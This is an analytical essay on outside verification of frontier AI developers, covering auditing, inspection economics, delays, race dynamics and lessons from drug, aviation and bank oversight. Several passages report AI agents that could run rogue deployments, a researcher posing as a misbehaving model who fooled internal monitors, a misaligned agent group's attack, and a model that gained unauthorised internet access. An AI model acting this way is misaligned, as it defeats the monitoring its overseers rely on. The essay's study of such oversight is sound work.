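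The Illinois law will add to demand for auditors in 2028. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly but worry that quality will suffer, so they propose tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements. They also suggest that auditors work in consortia, because few organisations have experts in AI evaluation, security and corporate governance. For example, an accounting firm could check whether managers followed their release policy while a specialist group tested the model.

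Evaluators can also save effort by asking several companies the same questions. METR did this for its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. METR says its broad, deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than a new assessment for each release.

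More staff would not solve every problem evaluators complain about. Some told Axios that their already short time with a model before its release is shrinking. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames these limits on evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill. A company could raise a usage limit or give evaluators another week even if the number of trained experts stayed the same.

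Even a well-staffed evaluator can be unable to verify a developer's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had already paid for the expertise, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's word about the safeguards it released.

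### The inspection game

Experts are scarce, so someone has to choose between many shallow checks and a few deep ones. Economics and arms control offer a simple model of that choice. *Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats offenders as people who weigh what they could gain against the chance and size of a penalty. *Inspection Games* (2002), by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, surveys the related problem of an inspector with limited resources facing someone who may secretly break an agreement.

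Suppose a company gains *b* if it cheats undetected and loses *P* if an inspector catches it. An inspection happens with probability *q* and detects cheating with probability *d*, so the chance of getting caught is *qd*. On average, cheating earns the company (1 − *qd*)*b* − *qdP*. When *qd* is at least *b*/(*b* + *P*), this is zero or less, so a company that cares only about its own gain has no reason to cheat.

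If *b* is 1 and *P* is 4, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 20%. An inspection that detects half of violations must then happen 40% of the time, while one that detects 90% must happen only about 22% of the time. The deeper inspection is cheaper overall if it costs less than 1.8 times as much as the shallow one, 1.8 being the ratio of the two detection rates. If it cost three times as much, more frequent shallow inspections would be better.

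The size of the penalty changes how often inspectors need to visit:

| Penalty, if the gain from cheating is 1 | Chance of getting caught needed to deter | Frequency if inspections detect 50% | Frequency if inspections detect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 80% | Impossible | 89% |

With the smallest penalty, shallow inspections can't deter cheating even if they happen every time. Only the deeper inspection works, so there is no point in comparing prices. Inspectors also need to keep their timing unpredictable. The company may know that they will examine two releases in five, but if it knows which two, it can cheat on the other three.

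### Where the game fails for AI

The calculation depends on *d*, the chance that an inspection detects cheating, and nobody knows what that is for AI companies. Inspectors who overestimate it may visit too rarely to deter cheating. If they believe that they detect 90% of violations and visit 22% of the time, but really detect 50%, the chance of getting caught is 11% and cheating is worth the risk.

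One way to estimate the detection rate is to stage violations and count how many the inspectors find. The three-week exercise at Anthropic tested the company's internal monitors in a similar way. The METR researcher, acting in place of a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's chain of thought. Outside auditors could test themselves by asking a few trusted employees to hide an undeclared model or falsify a record. But this would only measure how often the auditors detect the tricks that someone thought to try.

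Penalties for AI companies are also weak. When access is voluntary, an evaluator who finds a problem can publish it, if the contract allows, and hope the bad publicity hurts the company. The company may instead penalize the evaluator by not inviting them back. Until laws or contracts impose serious penalties for bad findings, the bottom rows of the table probably describe the industry better than the top ones.

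The game covers only deliberate cheating, which is its most serious limitation. A company may release a dangerous model because it does not know that the model is dangerous. A larger penalty might make the company search harder, but it can't deter the company from taking a risk it doesn't know about. Inspecting 40% of models with a test that catches half of hazards finds 20% of them, and inspecting 22% of models with a test that catches 90% finds about the same share. Either schedule would deter the cheating company in the example but leave about four in five accidental hazards undiscovered. To find accidental hazards, inspectors need to check every model that could do great harm.

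These cases need a different calculation. If *p* is the chance that a model is hazardous and *H* is the harm that acting on a finding would prevent, raising the detection rate from *d*₁ to *d*₂ is worth *p*(*d*₂ − *d*₁)*H* on average. Suppose that *p* is 1%, and that a deeper check raises detection from 50% to 90% but adds $5 million in spending and $1 million in expected losses from leaks. The deeper check is then worth doing if *H* exceeds $1.5 billion. If the company would act on only half of the findings, the threshold doubles to $3 billion.

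A chatbot that recommends recipes will never justify that expense. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into many companies' networks could plausibly cause far more than $3 billion of damage, even at odds of one in a hundred. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considered only its own losses would pay for a shallower check than the public needs.

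The timing of the check also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a company's own tests. A check just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm, so deeper access at that stage would add nothing to *H*. Spending the same money on a check during training might prevent much more harm.

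## Does deeper verification slow AI development?

Checking a model during training may prevent more harm than checking it just before release, but it may also delay development, depending on what has to wait for the result. If a check is a gate, the company can't start its next training run, use the model internally or release it until the model passes. Other checks run alongside development. For example, Anthropic finished training new models during METR's eleven-week assessment.

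A check can also run alongside the work and stop it only when something looks wrong. OpenAI monitors its own models this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert suggests a serious security breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even when nothing is paused, the monitoring requires extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

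### How much delay a gate causes

A required check delays a project only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. If a company needs another month to prepare a launch anyway, a three-week check during that month delays nothing. A step's slack is how long it can take without moving the finishing date, so a check of length *L* with slack *S* causes a delay of *L* − *S*, or zero if *S* is greater.

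A three-month check with one month of slack therefore delays the developer by two months. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, the developer ends up behind where it would have been by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4.

The long-run effect depends on whether verification holds up a model's release or its training. If a company has to wait two months before each release but can train the next model meanwhile, every model reaches the public two months late, and the delay doesn't grow. If it has to wait two months before each training run, the delays accumulate. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months, each twice as capable as the last. After two years its models are 64 times as capable as at the start. If the wait lengthens each generation to six months, they are only 16 times as capable.

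Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would restrict only release, so it would not prevent attacks during internal tests like the one in July.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and the true pace is quite uncertain. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an estimated speedup of about 2, with plausible values from 1.3 to 3, but not the time that capabilities take to double. If a speedup of 2 corresponds to a doubling time of four months, a speedup of 1.3 would correspond to about six months and a speedup of 3 to under three months. A two-month delay would then leave capabilities lower by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.7.

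Developers can make room for checks by planning ahead. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers avoid promising release dates and decide in advance which other projects could use their computers during a pause.

Developers can also avoid delay by keeping the check short. A company that gives evaluators only the time left before launch has made *L* equal to *S*, so the check never delays the launch, however much the evaluators miss. Evaluators have told Axios that their time with models before release is shrinking. A developer can then truthfully say that outside testing did not slow it down, but only because it limited the testing.

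### How quickly an audit goes out of date

When a check runs alongside development, the company loses little time, but the findings go out of date. If capability doubles every four months, then by the end of a four-month audit the developer may already have a model twice as capable as the one audited. Given METR's range for the pace, the newer model could be 1.6 to 2.8 times as capable.

METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November. Its conclusions covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so they were almost four months out of date. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

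Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. A finding that managers broke their own release rule in July will still be true in November, but a finding that a model was too weak in July to break into a well-defended network may not hold for its successor. Auditors can allow for this by requiring a margin. If the audit takes as long as capability takes to double, a model should pass only if its capability is less than half the level that would be dangerous.

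A two-week test would go out of date much less, by about 8% at the assumed pace, but it would find less. Evaluators who stay inside a company can avoid some of this trade-off because they don't have to start over with each model. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace was more current than its review of the risk report because METR received data until late October and published a week later.

### What stopped AI models in 2026

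OpenAI paused training at least twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security, the triggers were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety policy. Moving work to more secure systems delayed research further.

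In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

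With a four-month doubling time, losing 11 days of progress comes to about 6%, and losing two weeks comes to about 8%. Those figures assume that all progress stopped, which it did not, but they also leave out the longer hold on the largest run.

In both cases, OpenAI stopped only after a safety failure. It also relied on its own tests to decide when to restart in October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for a separate set of flaws they had found earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

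An outside assessment by a government helped delay one release. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and would first offer the model only to a small group of vetted partners (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had determined that the model had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The White House approved a wider launch in July, after more meetings and safety evaluations, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release*.

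The government had gone further in restricting Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later, the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The suspension resulted from an export-control order on models already in use, so it is weak evidence about how much routine verification would slow AI development.

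Independent evaluators have had less effect on timing. There is no public sign that METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, or the UK AI Security Institute's trouble testing the safeguards on GPT-5.5, delayed a release. Evaluators may have caused short, unannounced delays, for instance when a developer fixed a fault they had found.

### What is lost by waiting, and what trust might gain

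The best argument against deep verification is that delay harms people who would have benefited from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He argues for slower development, but his example also shows the harm it could do. OpenAI made a more immediate version of the argument about GPT-5.6, saying that restricting access keeps advanced tools from people who could benefit from them, including cybersecurity professionals.

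A gate can also favour large companies. A developer with several models can move its staff and computers to another model while it waits, but a start-up with only one may earn nothing until the check is over. If only American companies have to wait, foreign competitors gain time. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto himself thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

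These are good reasons to keep gates short and reserve them for the most capable models. But the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that outside evaluators slow development much. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI also lost weeks of training to its own safety failures. A two-week check that prevented a two-week pause would cause no net delay.

AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. On this view, customers and officials who trust the evidence will accept a new model sooner. The GPT-5.6 case gives this some support, since the launch went ahead after officials had seen more evaluations. If they had already had evidence they trusted, they might not have needed to hold the model back.

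In June, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. If a company needs those 30 days for its own tests anyway, the government's check adds no delay.

One launch shows little about whether customers buy sooner, though. The companies also have a commercial reason to promise that evaluation won't slow them down, and the promise can't hold in every case, because if evaluators find a serious danger, something has to be delayed for the finding to make any difference. thezvi makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that major developers already allow third-party testing but this does not mean the tests "have any teeth".

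### Why it matters who else has to wait

If every developer has to wait two months, all of them lose time but none falls behind the others. A developer that has to wait alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. In the table below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to do a thorough check, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
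| **A checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented. A developer that skips the check while its rival waits gets 4, because it takes the lead. If both skip, neither gets ahead and both face a greater risk of an accident, so each gets 1. Each developer scores higher by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip, although both would prefer that both check. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

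Verification can change the outcome if it comes with a penalty. Suppose a verifier always notices a skipped check and the penalty is 2. A developer that skips alone then gets 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it would get by checking. If both skip, each gets −1, so either would do better to check. Any penalty above 1 is enough if detection is certain, but it has to be above 2 if the verifier notices only half the time.

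*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

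A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

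| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More competing teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. So does information about each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Publishing evaluation results can therefore add to the risk. When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, it also told Anthropic's competitors how fast they would have to move to keep up.

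Information about precautions could have the opposite effect. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but its assumptions are enough to do it. If one of the two teams in the first row proves to the other that it will take every precaution, the rival can win more easily and has less reason to take risks. The rival's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team still wins a third of the time.

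If the rival ignored the proof and stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would be 44%. So a burden on one developer can make everyone safer, but most of the benefit depends on how its rivals respond.

The model greatly simplifies competition by assuming one race with one winner, while real companies release AI models repeatedly and share the market. Even so, it gives verifiers a reason to publish evidence about safety practices more freely than evidence about capability.

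### Verifying a joint slowdown

Some people want AI development to slow down. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want neutral rules that apply to all of them at once, and a way to confirm that a slowdown is happening.

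In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about these risks from the weaker models of the time.

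Amodei described evaluators working inside each company as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

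Ordinary checks would not produce the extra time he wants. A two-month check before release would add two months once, and a two-month check before each training run would take six generations to add a year. A longer slowdown needs an explicit agreement or law, which verification would support by letting each company see that the others are complying.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that links verification to slowing down. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work, and nobody resumes until adequate safeguards are in place. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models and notifies them all. Using one auditor might reduce the legal risk, since competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products could violate antitrust law. In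 a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett admit that the hard part is deciding what counts as a failure.

The signatories may not all want the same thing either. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed the July statement, as having in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". Such a limit would rule out only further acceleration, so a company could comply without slowing from its current pace.

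So far, Anthropic has not visibly slowed down unilaterally. Amodei published his September essay in the middle of METR's assessment, and METR still put the company's pace in October at about twice the earlier rate. This fits the argument that companies will not slow down without their rivals, although Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down.

METR's estimate also shows how hard a speed limit would be to verify. Suppose Anthropic promised to slow from 2 times its earlier pace to 1.5 times. Both figures lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so even a verifier with eleven weeks of deep access might not be able to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

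A verifier could more easily confirm that a particular training run had stopped, or that a model had passed its tests before the next run began, than that a company had kept to a speed limit on AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with the simplest measure, a temporary government-ordered pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A pause is much blunter than a speed limit, but a company would find it harder to break it while claiming to comply.

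## What do drug approval, aviation and bank supervision show?

Outside verification of AI developers is too recent to show how thorough checks affect an industry over decades, but drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and banks have been subject to such checks for much longer. In the United States, drug reviewers can keep a product off the market until the evidence satisfies them. Aviation officials let manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification work, and bank examiners work inside the largest banks all year.

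### Faster drug reviews

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs clinical trials and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The physician Aaron Kesselheim explains in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that FDA reviewers usually analyse the data from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them. If the reviewers find problems, the company can address them and apply again.

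In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies would pay fees towards the cost of reviews and the FDA would aim to finish them within set times. To collect the fees, the FDA had to keep up its own spending on reviews, so the fees added to the budget instead of replacing it.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the results ten years later. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fees had paid for an increase from about 1,300 reviewers in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs, which are those the FDA doesn't expect to be much better than existing treatments. But the time for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose from 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2001. Approval times for biologics,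 a class of medicines that includes vaccines, went up and down without a clear trend.

A comparison of 1993 with 2001 can't separate the effect of extra reviewers from everything else that changed. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period that includes many years before the law as well as after it. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more to review times than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

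That estimate can't hold for an increase as large as the one GAO reported, because 1,000 extra staff would then shorten reviews by 33 months, more than the median review took in 1993. It's still plausible that extra staff shorten reviews, since hiring more reviewers when there is a backlog reduces the time applications wait without making anyone work less carefully.

More evaluators might not speed up AI releases in the same way. The FDA can make companies wait, so a shortage of reviewers causes delay. Most AI evaluators can't make a developer wait, so a shortage mainly means less testing and more missed problems. Spending more on evaluators would therefore improve the checks before it saved any time. If governments later require AI companies to pass a check before release, they should expect queues unless they also pay for enough evaluators.

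### What the speed may have cost in safety

Critics of the user-fee law worried that reviewers under pressure would approve dangerous drugs. According to GAO, companies had withdrawn 1.56% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But GAO also found that the rate rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. The FDA objected that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that a handful of withdrawals could greatly change the four-year rates.

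The FDA's objection is sound. Withdrawal is also a crude measure of a reviewer's mistakes. Some drugs left the market because doctors and patients had used them wrongly, and others because they had side effects too rare to appear in the trials. A slower review of the same trial data would not have found them.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) weighed the harm of getting drugs sooner against the benefit. It used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that earlier access was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. The combined gains were estimated to be equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

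By comparison, they estimated that withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. On these figures, the benefits of faster review clearly outweighed the harm.

However, the estimate of harm relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and many cases go unreported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, it included 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues had published a much higher estimate in *The Lancet* in 2005, after comparing Californian patients who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They calculated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, and that 44% of such heart attacks were fatal.

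Even the lower figure implies almost 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the figure Philipson's team used, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 years, or eleven times the supposed upper bound for all withdrawn drugs. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that Graham's death estimates came from a mathematical model based on many assumptions.

Even if Graham was right, the law may have done more good than harm, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. If a slower review had more than a 22% chance of keeping the drug off the market, the expected loss from Vioxx exceeds the lower estimate of the law's benefit, 140,000 years of life. If the chance was more than 49%, the loss exceeds the higher estimate too. Nobody knows what the chance was, so the study doesn't show whether the law did more good than harm.

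The same difficulty would arise in weighing the costs and benefits of checking AI models. Faster release brings many modest benefits that economists can estimate from sales, while most of the possible harm might come from one rare failure. Economists studying several years without such a failure could easily conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

### Deadlines and rushed decisions

Deadlines might affect safety even if faster review in general does not. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The association was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

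A drug's chemistry doesn't depend on the calendar, so this is better evidence about haste than a comparison of different decades. It still doesn't prove that haste caused the harm. Regulators may leave difficult applications until just before a holiday, and those drugs would have carried more risk whenever they were approved. But it is plausible that regulators ask fewer questions when they want to finish by the end of the month, and the pattern fits that explanation.

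AI evaluators often work to a launch date the developer sets, and they have less power than the FDA to postpone it. A fixed date does the least harm if evaluators can say publicly which tests they didn't finish, or if they automatically get more time when they can't explain a result.

In July 2025, the FDA began a pilot programme to complete some reviews in one or two months instead of six to eight, partly by letting companies submit most of an application before a clinical trial ended. Kesselheim doubted that the FDA had the resources to review drugs that quickly and wondered what corners it would cut. The agency has awarded 22 vouchers for these reviews, but none since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The US health department says the pilot is still running.

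The pilot is too new to provide much evidence about safety, but starting a review early is useful for AI. Evaluators who read a developer's training records during a run have less left to check when it ends, so the same amount of checking can delay release less. The final model would still need its own tests, since an ability may appear late in training.

Hurrying reviews can also take resources from other work. GAO found that after 1992 a shrinking share of the FDA's budget went to activities the fees did not cover, such as regulating food and medical devices. Scientists on the review staff also left at higher rates than their counterparts in other federal health agencies. By 2017, drug companies were paying 75% of the cost of scientific review (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2017, *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding*). An evaluator whose income depends on pre-release assessments could similarly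 neglect research on better tests, or investigations of problems that emerge after release.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Aviation regulators reduce delay in another way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it delegates parts of the work to the manufacturer under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives do certification work on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft well and are already on site, so the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a government engineer to learn the design. But their employer loses money whenever they hold up an aircraft.

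The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing needed only an amended certificate, not a new one, because the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). But the aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

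A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Investigators identified MCAS as a contributor to both accidents. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the authorized representatives had inherent conflicts of interest, that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that pressure to keep up production had put safety at risk. The committee's final report, prepared by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed Boeing's managers and engineers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

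The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a more restrained conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models.

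Understaffing was part of the problem. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. That is still nearly twice the number of technical staff METR has for the whole AI industry.

Boeing tried to influence the regulator even under the scrutiny that followed the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose staff began hearing from whistleblowers in April 2019, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and pilots' reaction time was among the things it most needed to know.

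These inquiries are better evidence of how delegated certification fails than of how often it fails. Too little of what Boeing's staff knew reached the FAA, which had the authority to act on it. The inquiries can't show how often delegation fails because they examined one disaster, not a sample of aircraft certified with and without delegation. Manufacturers' employees have also helped certify many safe aircraft.

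Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In February 2021 the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, was pressing the FAA to implement it without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's certification unit could reliably identify serious safety problems in the future.

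An AI company's internal safety team is in a similar position to Boeing's authorized representatives, except that no regulator appoints or supervises it. Outside evaluators could save time by relying on the team's work, but they need enough expertise to notice when an explanation leaves something out. They also need to speak to the team without managers present.

The amended certificate shows why evaluators should be wary of how companies describe new models. A developer may call a model a minor update and ask for a lighter check, even though it has been trained for longer or given new tools. Evaluators should decide how much to retest based on what has changed. A new ability to act without human approval should get a full check, even if the rest of the system is familiar.

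The grounding also shows how long a delay a missed fault can cause. A deeper check that added two months to certification would have saved time on average if it reduced the chance of a 20-month grounding by more than 10 percentage points, and preventing any of the 346 deaths would have been a further benefit.

### Products that keep changing

A pill still contains the same chemical five years after its approval. Drug reviewers can also measure well-defined outcomes, such as whether patients survive. Aircraft engineers have long lists of known failures to test for, although the Boeing 737 MAX shows that new software can introduce a failure that regulators don't understand. AI evaluators have no settled test for whether a model would try to escape human control, and a newer model may soon replace the one they are testing.

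AI evaluators therefore can't take as long as drug reviewers do. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier examples, a developer could have a model about eleven times as capable by the end of a 14-month review, and the approved model would be obsolete even if it were safe.

Those who verify AI developers can copy drug regulators' practice of monitoring a product after approval. GAO thought the rise in drug withdrawals showed a need for better monitoring of drugs already on sale, and the FDA planned to spend about $71 million of its fees on this over five years. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster than Merck withdrew Vioxx, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, and an AI agent can do serious damage before anyone notices.

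Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest, and periodic in-depth audits of a company's governance and safety culture, which change slowly. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Auditors could then examine a company's decision-making about as patiently as regulators review a drug, without every model having to wait for them to finish.

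### Examiners who stay

Banks also change constantly, making new loans and trades every day, so a one-off approval would soon be out of date. US supervisors therefore assign teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal reports, check samples of loans and question managers, and their agencies can order a bank to fix any problems they find. Anthropic has drawn on this model to explain its embedded evaluators.

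It is hard to tell from banks' results whether closer supervision works. Supervisors spend the most time on large and risky banks, so the banks with the most examiners may also have the most trouble, even if the examiners prevent many problems. A fair comparison needs similar banks that receive different amounts of attention for reasons unrelated to their risk.

Suppose two banks have the same size and similar loans, but one is the largest in its supervisory district and the other is the fifth largest in another district. If supervisors concentrate on the largest bank in each district, the first will get more attention. Researchers could then compare many such pairs. If the closely supervised banks took fewer risks but grew just as fast, supervision would probably be making them safer without slowing their growth.

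There are too few frontier AI developers to pair up like this. The companies with the most worrying models may also admit the most evaluators, in which case a simple count of incidents would make the evaluators look useless. Evaluators could get around this by choosing at random which of a company's internal projects to examine closely. Comparing those projects with the rest would show whether close attention led to fewer failures, as long as the company didn't learn in advance which projects the evaluators had chosen.

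Even a well-informed examiner may become reluctant to challenge a bank. Examiners who work with the same managers for years rely on them for explanations and may come to share their idea of what is normal. Large American banks had resident examiners before the financial crisis of 2008, so being on site did not ensure that examiners saw every danger or made banks deal with it.

Embedded AI evaluators may be even more inclined to defer than bank examiners, because an AI company, unlike a bank, can decline to invite them back. Rotating evaluators often would keep them from getting too close to the company's staff, but it would also lose what they had learned. METR's view of Anthropic kept changing as it learned more, so replacing its team every month would have been a mistake. It might be better to keep the same people on site to gather evidence and have colleagues who have never worked with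 the company's staff review their conclusions.

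## What happened when outside evaluators moved into AI companies?

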